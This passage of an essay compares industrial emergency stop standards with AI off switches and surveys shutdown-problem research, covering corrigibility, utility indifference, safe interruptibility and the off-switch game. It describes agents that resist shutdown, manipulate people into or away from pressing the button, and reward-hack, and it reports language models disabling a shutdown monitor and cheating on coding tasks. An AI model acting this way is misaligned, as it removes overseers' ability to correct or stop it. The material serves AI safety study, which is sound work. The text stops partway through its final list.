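# Industrial emergency stop buttons and AI off switches: how far the comparison holds

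## What does an industrial emergency stop guarantee, and what does it assume?

An emergency stop, or e-stop, is a function that lets a person end or avert a hazard by stopping a machine with a single action. The control that triggers it is usually a red button on factory equipment, and may be a cord along a conveyor. Many people picture the off switch of an AI system the same way, as a red button that somebody can always press. This idea also appears in law. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law deals with halting dangerous activity, that the European Union's AI Act calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure on high-risk systems.

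The idea that people can always cut the power is about as old as the computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk, mentioned in passing that switching off the power at strategic moments might keep thinking machines subordinate. He found this only partly comforting, because people would still feel humbled. There was little need for the switch at the time, because computers broke down so often. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, reports that Cambridge's EDSAC computer, in its early days, typically ran for minutes between failures.

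In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Theorists usually describe its goal with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. An "off switch" is any means by which people can halt an AI system, and it matters a great deal which means they use. A stop request is a message telling the agent to stop, and it takes effect only if the agent complies. In an imposed stop, someone halts the agent from outside by cutting the power, ending the process or revoking its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems.

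Perez explains why imposed stops work on software. A language model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate, ordinary program with access to the email account sends the email. If someone revokes that program's access, no email goes out, whatever the model writes. A factory e-stop is always an imposed stop, because it doesn't depend on the machine complying with a request.

### What the standard requires

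The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known to engineers as ISO 13850, sets the rules for industrial emergency stop buttons. It applies to nearly all machines, whatever energy drives them. It exempts hand-held and hand-operated machines, as well as machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Someone therefore has to establish that stopping the machine would reduce the risk before anyone fits a button.

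Clause 4.1.1 contains most of the relevant requirements. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The function must be available at all times and in every operating mode, and it must override whatever else the machine is doing without impairing other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Once triggered, the stop must hold until a person deliberately resets it, and until then no start command may affect what it stopped. The reset must not restart the machine, but only allow a person to restart it with a separate action.

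The stop must also end hazardous movement without creating new hazards or requiring anyone to do anything more. This can mean decelerating at a particular rate or shutting down in a fixed sequence. Some equipment may have to stay on throughout. One example in the standard is the magnetic chuck, an electromagnet that grips a workpiece. If it lost power, it could release a workpiece that was still spinning.

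Under the most demanding part of the clause, designers must ensure that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A worker who sees a sleeve go into the rollers should not have to wonder whether stopping the line will ruin a batch, drop a load or hurt someone further along. The designer is supposed to have worked that out beforehand, when there was time to think.

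ISO classifies the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and does not allow it to replace guards and other safeguards. This makes sense because the emergency has usually begun by the time someone reaches for the button.

By default, an emergency stop button halts the whole machine. ISO calls the part of the machinery that a given e-stop device halts its span of control, and lets designers divide an installation into several spans where stopping everything at once could create additional hazards or needlessly disrupt production. The spans may overlap, but each must be identifiable, and people must be able to readily associate each button with the hazard it ends. When setting the boundaries, designers are to consider which parts of the machine a person can see and how that person would recognise trouble, by sight, noise or smell.

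A machine's stop category determines how it comes to rest. IEC 60204-1, the companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. An emergency stop may use only category 0 or category 1, so every compliant e-stop ends with no power going to the moving parts. A risk assessment decides which of the two to use. These rules may change soon, because ISO began a periodic review of the 2015 text, the third edition, on 15 October 2025. That edition was still current in April 2026.

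### From the button to the motor

A standard can require the stop to be available at all times, but hardware fails, and safety engineers quantify how often. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Siemens paper, quotes these figures for a reference e-stop circuit that Siemens publishes as a worked example. The circuit has three subsystems, and the signal from a button press passes through them in order.

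In the detection stage, the button feeds two channels and an input module compares them, so a broken wire or a stuck contact shows up as a mismatch. In the evaluation stage, a fail-safe controller, which is an industrial computer built for safety functions, registers the press and switches its outputs off. In the reaction stage, two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches that carry the current to the motor, cut the power. Either contactor can do this alone, and the circuit monitors both.

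| Subsystem | Main parts | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | E-stop button, two channels | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Input module, controller, output module | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two monitored contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole chain | | about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

A dangerous failure is one that leaves the stop unable to work when someone needs it. A fault that halts the machine for no reason does not count. With 8,760 hours in a year, the total comes to one dangerous failure in roughly 15,500 years of running, so a manufacturer with 15,500 such machines running round the clock should expect about one dangerous failure a year among them. About two thirds of the total comes from the controller and its modules, and the button itself contributes the least.

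The figure is less certain than its three digits suggest. A parallel method, from the standard IEC 62061, gives 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ for the same circuit, or one failure in about 9,200 years, mostly because it rates the contactors as about five times more likely to fail. Both methods calculate the figure from component data. For a contactor, engineers start with the number of switching cycles after which a tenth of such parts have failed, and combine it with the fraction of failures that are dangerous and the planned years of service. They then lower the estimated failure rate to account for the faults that the circuit's monitoring detects, here at least 99% of the dangerous ones. Because one event could disable both channels, they also allow for common causes, which the IEC 62061 calculation puts at 10%.

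All of these inputs describe wear, defects and chance. A contactor, for example, welds shut because it has carried too much current. The calculation has no term for a machine that works against the circuit, because lathes and conveyors don't do that. ISO similarly attributes emergencies to human interaction, external influences, or the malfunction or failure of some part of the machine. The 15,500-year figure is therefore a sound estimate of how often the parts will fail when someone presses the button. Pressing it leads to safety only if some further conditions hold, and the calculation assumes that they do.

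### Removing the power

One of those conditions is that the machine is fail-passive, which means that removing its power brings it to a safe state, where it can do no further harm. Most factory machines are fail-passive. When a saw loses power, for example, its blade coasts to a stop and needs no energy or computation to stay still.

Cutting the power does not make a walking humanoid robot safe. The robot stays upright only because motors and software keep correcting its balance, so if someone cuts the power mid-stride, it falls, perhaps onto the person the stop should have protected. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which requires power and working software. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch with the machinery standards the fail-passive gap.

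To find exactly where conventional methods fail, the researchers built an ordinary safety system around a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, which moved one-inch cubes about a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a set of beams that detects anything crossing it, covered the open side, with an e-stop button as backup. Detection and evaluation used standard safety-rated parts. But the cell had no contactors, which are straightforward to certify on an ordinary machine but which a humanoid has to do without. Instead, the controller sent a wireless message to the robot, whose own balancing software then had to stop it while keeping it upright. Nobody has established a dangerous-failure rate for that software, which runs on a computer with no safety rating, so the chain as a whole has no figure to compare with the 7.35 × 10⁻⁹.

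In 12 trials, researchers cut communication with the moving robot, three times by each of four methods: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting the antenna, disconnecting the wired link and stopping the safety controller. Every time, the robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. This is encouraging, but 12 trials provide very little evidence about rare failures, and certified e-stop circuits are rated in failures per hundred million hours. If the robot fell in one stop out of ten, there would still be more than a one-in-four chance of seeing no falls in 12 trials.

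Stopping faster is not always safer for such a robot, either. With both feet on the ground it can brake quickly. With one foot in the air it has to place the step first, and too abrupt a halt can tip it over. The uncertainty then spreads to the layout of the cell, because the standard rule for placing a light curtain is

S = K × T + C

where S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard, K is the speed of an approaching person (1,600 millimetres per second for someone walking), T is the total time the system takes to stop, and C is an allowance for how far a body part can get through the beams before they register it. The worst-case stopping time in the Siemens cell was about 1.1 seconds, so the first term alone comes to some 1.76 metres, more than the short side of the workspace. Up to a full second of that time is the robot finding its balance, the part that nobody can yet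 certify.

Ding and colleagues tentatively liken the standing halt to a category 1 stop and leave the classification open. If the power stays on for as long as the robot stands, though, the halt seems closer to category 2, which the rules do not allow for an emergency stop.

Humanoids are a new case of an older problem. Perez explains that in a refinery or chemical reactor, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators wanted to prevent. Plant engineers therefore plan a shutdown sequence in advance and have automatic controls carry it out. They commonly design those controls so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state. The machinery standard allows for such cases with its fixed shutdown sequences. It therefore assumes that somebody has already identified a safe state and that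 the machine can reach it without further help. A well-designed refinery can meet that condition, but a humanoid meets it only while its balancing software keeps working.

### Somebody has to press

An emergency stop button works only if someone presses it, and no standard can guarantee that anyone will. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old man fell near the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, on the Boston-area subway. The machinery caught his coat, which tightened around his neck. Braddish reports in *Escalator accident* that surveillance video shows more than a dozen commuters walking past. The escalator had red buttons labelled "STOP" at the top and bottom, and the transit authority has since stressed that anyone may press them in an emergency. None of the passers-by did. The first emergency call came roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator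 World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died in hospital ten days later.

This was an unusually easy case for an e-stop because the hazard was in plain view, the button was marked and close by, pressing it took no permission or expertise, and stopping would have helped. Perez records that two riders pulled at the man briefly before moving on, so even some people who were willing to do something did not press the button.

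Riders who know about the button are probably more likely to use it. After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use it. In late July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and this time a bystander hit the emergency stop (Axios, 2026). Perez said this took about two minutes. Two incidents cannot show that the campaign made the difference, since by July the earlier death had been in the news for months. The neighbouring City of Cambridge evidently thinks familiarity helps, since its *Escalator Safety* (2026) page advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach.

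However, publicizing a stop button can encourage misuse. Washington's transit authority at first didn't advertise its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled someone. The fear was reasonable, because an escalator's emergency stop takes effect immediately and can injure the people standing on it. So even this simple button doesn't quite meet the ideal that nobody should need to think before pressing it.

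Even trained people with a formal duty to act often don't. Pilots are required to abandon a landing approach that has become unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project cited by Perez. In other settings, the person who sees the danger may lack the authority to act on it. US federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of a process plant to "qualified operators". California went further after a 2012 refinery fire and required refinery employers to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, but the operator in charge of the unit still gives the order.

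### Tampering with the stop

The failure-rate calculation also assumes that nobody interferes with the circuit. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the safety controllers, the devices meant to bring the plant to a safe state. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Perez concludes that a safety layer that runs on software is itself a target. No component had worn out, so a failure rate computed from component data would have been the same before and after the infection, even though the protection might no longer have worked.

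People were behind Triton, and courts have long dealt with people who resist the law through bribery or evidence tampering. When Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, the courts pursued the company and its staff, because the cars had no part in the scheme. Machines, on this view, "stay inert", as Perez puts it: a train resists stopping only through its momentum, and a chemical reaction only through its thermodynamics. Every guarantee in the e-stop standard depends on that premise. An AI agent capable enough to model its own off switch, and to act on what it works out, may not satisfy it. Researchers use the term "shutdown problem" for the task of designing a useful agent that stops when told to and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the order.

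## Why would an agent with a goal interfere with its own off switch?

An AI agent chooses whichever action best serves its goal, and it can do more for almost any goal while it is running than after somebody has switched it off. If it understands that people might switch it off and can make that less likely, it has a reason to do so. This argument doesn't depend on the agent fearing death.

An agent can have a reason to disable its off switch without anyone building in a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee, and points out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the fuller passage from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Russell concludes that disabling the off switch becomes a necessary step in fetching the coffee, and that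 the same goes for curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) put the argument in mathematical form. It credits the basic observation to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro and applies it to changes of goal as well as to shutdown. Suppose programmers give an agent a goal U and later realise that they should have given it a different goal, U*. Even if the agent understands that they meant U*, it chooses actions by how well they serve U, and a future in which it pursues U* scores badly on U. It therefore has a reason to stop the programmers from changing its goal, and perhaps to hide the mismatch from them. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off.

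Programmers can easily make simple agents stop at the press of a button. The problem arises when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, manipulating people into not pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* gives DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as an example of an agent too simple to do this. MuZero, like a lathe, doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them from doing so, so its goals don't affect whether it stops.

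Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalising the agent for deception or for blocking its button, because the agent would still gain by avoiding shutdown and so would search for methods that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread, so that it fights the heating coil. They argue that programmers should not build a system that runs such a search, even if the search would fail.

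### A model with one button

The model has three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action, which may be to shut down. If the programmers don't press the button, a normal utility function scores the result. They wrote this function as a first attempt at stating their goals and don't fully trust it, so they want a button. If they press it, a shutdown utility function applies instead, which gives a high score for shutting down and a low one for anything else.

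The combined function should meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues stress that they don't expect anyone to attach such a button to a real agent. They chose shutdown, a crude form of correction, because it is simple enough to analyse. Their button stands for correction in general, unlike an e-stop, which is hardware with a specification.

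The difficulty is the size of the payoff for shutting down. Suppose the agent gets 10 if it leaves the button alone and nobody presses it, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent could also resist, which lowers that chance to 0.1, or provoke a press, which raises it to 0.9. Either manipulation takes effort, so the agent then gets only 9 if nobody presses the button. The table shows the expected value of each action for three shutdown payoffs.

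| Action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Payoff 5 | Payoff 10 | Payoff 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 0.5 | 7.5 | **10** | 11 |
| Resist | 9 | 0.1 | **8.6** | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 9.9 | **11.7** |

The agent resists when the payoff is 5 and provokes a press when it is 12. If the payoff is c, leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5c, resisting is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, and provoking a press is worth 0.9 + 0.9c. The agent therefore resists if c is below 7.75, provokes a press if c is above 10.25, and leaves the button alone in between.

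Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds always exist. By their Theorem 1, if an agent has a costly action that makes a press less likely, there is some payoff below which it prefers that action to leaving the button alone. Theorem 2 is the mirror image, for actions that make a press more likely. In the example, both thresholds come from one formula:

c = v ± (q × k) / d

Here v is the value of the manipulative action if nobody presses the button (9), q is the chance that nobody presses it if the agent leaves it alone (0.5), k is the value the agent loses by manipulating (1), and d is how much manipulation shifts the chance of a press (0.4). The result is 9 ± 1.25.

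The range between the thresholds shrinks as the agent loses less utility by manipulating people. If manipulation reduced its utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the payoff would have to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. More capable agents can presumably manipulate people with less loss of utility, which leaves less room for error in setting the payoff.

An agent that seeks its own shutdown could be dangerous. People press the button when they see something alarming, so if the agent can't reach the button itself and the payoff from shutdown is high enough, it might do deliberate harm to make them press it.

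### Utility indifference

A payoff of 10 solves the problem in the example because it equals the most the agent can get if nobody presses, so the agent gains nothing by steering towards either case. But this works only while that maximum stays at 10. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that wins the lottery. If the win raises the maximum to 20, and manipulation still lowers it by 1, the agent will resist a press at any payoff below 17.75. If the maximum falls to 5, the agent will provoke a press at any payoff above 5.25.

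The payoff for being shut down therefore has to track what the agent expects to gain by staying on, an approach known as utility indifference. Armstrong (2010) proposed it in *Utility indifference* for a case in which a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of treachery. A very capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued its own destruction as much as success, it could skip that step, making its plan simpler and less likely to fail. The explosives would then still work when the person needed them. Armstrong's method adds a correction to the utility of the outcomes in which the explosion happens, so that their average utility matches that of the outcomes in which it doesn't. This doesn't require anyone to understand what the AI values.

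In the button model, the payoff after a press becomes

shutdown utility + (expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if somebody does)

with a separate correction, the part in brackets, for each possible first action. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 whether or not anybody presses, and resisting or provoking is worth 9 either way. The chance of a press drops out of the calculation, so the agent won't pay even a tiny cost to change it. It still shuts down after a press, because by then the correction is fixed and shutting down is the best remaining option.

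This agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to strange choices. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value if nobody presses is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press too. The agent therefore builds the arm, which shuts it down whenever the coin lands tails. If it could not reach the button, it might instead commit itself to destructive acts after any bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

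The method also doesn't carry over to systems the agent builds. Suppose the agent is writing software to run machinery on a construction site, and a little extra work would make the machinery halt when the button is pressed. That work would detract from the agent's normal goal. If the machinery keeps running dangerously after a press, the correction fully compensates the agent, so it skips the work. Soares and colleagues note that a later version of Armstrong's method avoids this failure but still makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

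Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that an indifferent agent also has no reason to preserve equipment that matters only during a shutdown, including the button itself. If the button's cable works loose, the agent would spend a minute reconnecting it and gain nothing. Soares and colleagues require much more of a corrigible agent, including that it tend to repair a broken shutdown button or at least tell its programmers about the fault. An indifferent agent won't attack its off switch, but somebody else has to keep the switch working, much as monitoring does in an e-stop circuit.

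Jessica Taylor proposed an improved version, causal indifference, in 2016. The agent scores each plan both for if it receives a shutdown instruction and for if it doesn't, and ignores how the plan affects which of these happens. It therefore has a reason to prepare for the instruction, and to build machinery that stops on command, but no reason to influence whether the instruction comes. Carey and Everitt note that it also has no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may not realise that they should shut it down.

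An obedient agent could also avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a sensible overseer won't switch it off if doing so would cause serious harm. Carey and Everitt therefore require that people can always shut the agent down without being worse off for it. This resembles the rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing an e-stop.

Someone also has to define what shutting down means. An agent confined to one computer can save its state and turn off the power. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is halfway through constructing a building. Dropping control of its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the structure could keep parts of the agent running for days. Carey and Everitt add that "just pull the plug" may be dangerous when a system runs an electricity network, and useless when it has passed its work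 to other agents. The humanoid robot that falls when it loses power is a simple case of the same problem.

### Do the results depend on utility functions?

Soares and colleagues' theorems cover agents that maximise expected utility, which real systems may not do. Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, assuming only that their preferences meet certain conditions.

In the setting for Thornley's first theorem, an agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and none of these costs it anything. If it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers the outcome in which somebody presses, it will try to cause one. This holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

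- Its preference between two options doesn't change when other options become available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It plans at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- Shifting probability between prospects that it rates equally makes no difference to it.
- It doesn't mind manipulating the button as such, and cares only about what follows.

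An agent with no preference about the button would avoid this result, but Thornley's second theorem shows that this is hard to achieve. The theorem keeps the conditions on consistency (the top two in the list) and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or rates them exactly equal. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it may run for a short or a long time and find between zero and five facts. There are then six possible short runs and six possible long runs, which gives 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. Among runs of the same length, a useful agent prefers more facts to fewer. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, since a tie with two would make those two equal. At most six of the 36 pairs are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about how long it runs.

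The remaining theorem covers cases where manipulation requires a sacrifice, and shows that a patient agent will sometimes manipulate anyway. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 now, and sees no value in an idle period before shutdown. It will then give up the 50 facts if doing so prevents a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A more patient agent will sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

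The condition that looks easiest to break is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with its button, since developers could train it to dislike doing so. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this training. If they punished the agent every time it blocked somebody's way to the button, it might learn to avoid only that act, and not threats, misleading arguments or decoy buttons. The aversion might also be too weak to hold when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity.

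### A reply to the theorems

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues against using the proofs as evidence that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because people would be unable to switch it off. It doesn't dispute the proofs themselves. One objection is that an agent, unlike the coffee robot with its single goal, may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on can serve one of them while damaging the rest. A catastrophe would also ruin a great many goals, so an agent about to cause one might have good reasons to stop.

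Thorstad answers Thornley with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat the thing until its owner asks it to drop it, and then it prefers to drop it. Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down, and a request could change those preferences in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, which should make carrying on less attractive to the agent. It also means that resisting would go against somebody's stated wishes. An agent that cares about those wishes would prefer not to manipulate the button, so it fails one of Thornley's conditions without any special training. Thorstad grants that nobody can make an agent that always does what people want, but thinks an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic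 warning.

The strength of this argument depends on what the agent cares about. A shutdown request is evidence that somebody fears a bad outcome, but if the robot's goal covers only coffee, that evidence gives it no reason to stop. The same is true of the agent that knows its programmers meant U* but pursues U anyway. Thorstad accepts that indifference to human wishes would bring the problem back, and asks people who predict catastrophe to argue that agents will be indifferent instead of assuming it. This seems fair, but it is less reassuring to somebody designing an off switch, because people will need the switch most when the agent cares less about their wishes than they thought.

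Thorstad also argues that some remedies sacrifice too much performance. Thornley and collaborators have trained agents to violate completeness, so that they have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. In a simple grid game, such an agent chooses at random whether to press a button that gives it more time to collect coins, no matter how many coins the extra time would bring. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and doubts that it is justified until there is better evidence that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

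### Two other proposals

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal, with barriers that block shutdown until it has done useful work. If it became capable enough to break through the barriers, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. As Theorem 2 describes, the agent would have an incentive to frighten or annoy people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such failures would be safe and that developers could then adjust the barriers and try again. Conitzer, who develops a similar scheme, warns that the agent might first release other powerful systems to ensure its own shutdown.

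In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) first lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing one. For each action, the agent then earns the reward it would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. It should therefore act as its original goal recommends and still accept correction. Hudson proves that this meets four of Soares and colleagues' five requirements. An extension covers other agents that the agent builds, but assumes that somebody can already list the actions that would create uncorrectable ones.

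Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they were planning to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with an ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. They still cheated in about 92% of cases with the transformed goal.

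## Can learning rules or uncertainty make an agent leave the switch alone?

Developers train many AI agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to prefer the actions that earn more. If people often stop such an agent in a particular place, it earns less there and may learn to avoid that place without learning that it has an off switch. One proposal from 2016 changes the learning rule so that interruptions don't influence what the agent learns. Another from the same year leaves the agent unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to let them decide whether to switch it off.

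### A robot that learns to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort, although the person only wanted to keep it out of the rain.

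In Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, pressing the button temporarily replaces the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The replacement might make a robot stop moving or step back from a cliff. The agent's record of events looks as if the agent chose those actions itself, so the interruption doesn't appear as a feature of the task. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it eventually behaves as would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

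Replacing the policy is only half of the solution, because some learning rules still count the lost reward. Suppose an agent values each reward at half as much for every step it has to wait. It can take a route that earns 1 at every step, worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, or stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, worth 1.8. On the better route, people can interrupt it at the second step, which costs it that step's reward. If they do so at least half the time, the route is worth at most

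1 + (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 = 1.75

The middle term is the second step's reward, halved because it comes later and halved again for the risk of interruption. The last 0.5 is the value of everything after that, assuming no more interruptions. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore settles for 1.8 and never goes where anyone could stop it.

### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step, it moves the relevant entry towards

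reward + discount × value of the best next action

The best next action is the one with the highest value in the table, whatever the agent actually does next, so an interruption that forces a worse action doesn't lower the previous step's entry. In the example, the better route keeps its value of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, while staying put for one step is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. The agent keeps choosing the better route no matter how often people stop it there.

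A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. When an interruption forces a poor action, that action's low value reduces the value of the step that led to it, and Sarsa learns to avoid that step. The repair changes one term in the update, drawing the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa then learns the same behaviour as Q-learning in the long run. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) shows that the repair amounts to a corrective reward like the one in utility indifference, and that for Q-learning this correction is always zero.

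These proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. If every press worked, the agent might never find out what lies beyond a spot where people always stop it. So some presses have to fail while the agent is learning, and the chance that a press works approaches 1 without reaching it in any finite time. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions sets this chance at 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, about one press in fourteen would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows the agent's exploration. An e-stop designed to fail this way would breach the ISO requirement that the function be available at all times.

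### "Google's big red button"

The paper came partly from Google DeepMind, and the press took it to describe an off switch. Newsweek reported in 2016 that the work would prevent advanced machines from ignoring turn-off commands and going rogue. ITPro went further with the headline *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful*. The phrase "big red button" appears in the paper's own abstract. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of their result for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, and offer this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

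But the paper doesn't describe a new way to halt an agent. The follow-up *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) calls the press description misleading because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". The hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that, apart from the failures they build in on purpose, the override always works once it starts and the agent cannot rewrite it. They also assume that the designers gave the agent a correct reward function. This is a large assumption for an off switch, because a mistaken goal is one of the main reasons for wanting one. If the reward is wrong, a Q-learning agent will keep learning the wrong behaviour, because it ignores the interruptions that might have corrected it.

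Like an indifferent agent, a safely interruptible one won't prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. The robot ought to put its work in order beforehand, and they suggest that getting it to do so may need a completely different solution.

### Testing the learning rules

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained four algorithms in a small grid world. A supervisor might freeze the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In a second world, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random.

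| Algorithm | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Repaired Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The two algorithms that left the switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignore anything that changes their actions, including damage they do to themselves. A designer can avoid this by treating the whisky's effect as part of the world rather than as interference with the agent's actions, but then someone has to decide in advance which effects belong in each category.

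Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a whole policy and keep the changes that earn more reward, could be made safely interruptible. Evolution strategies, which belong to this group, did worse than ordinary Sarsa in another of Langlois and Everitt's tests. In that test, the agent could earn 2 by doing a real task properly or 3 by exploiting a flaw in the reward. A supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies produced a policy that did the task properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both, and the supervisor caught it every time, which at least showed that the reward was flawed.

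Researchers are still working on the problem for policy-gradient methods, a common form of policy search. *SafeExplorer* (2026) deals with agents that share control with a recovery system, which takes over in dangerous situations. Earlier methods either learned from the combined record of both systems' actions without correcting the resulting bias, discarded the recovery system's actions, or imitated them. The paper derives a correction for the bias.

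Interruptions can also disrupt an agent's memory. Q-learning's table has no memory of the last few minutes, but many modern agents carry an internal state from one step to the next. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of drone navigation, found that interruptions left less information about the task in that state and raised the risk of a collision after the agent regained control. Three redesigned agents handled interruptions better. ISO requires a separate restart after an e-stop, which guards against a similar danger on machines.

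The guarantee can also fail when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Each car gets rewards for speed and a small penalty for driving too close. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it, even on a snowy road. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that removing the interrupted steps from the cars' training data helps, provided the cars can detect interruptions.

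### The off-switch game

An agent that ignores interruptions throws away the information that a press carries about possible danger. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, instead make the information the agent's reason to keep its switch. Their robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering one action and has three moves:

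- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the off switch.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

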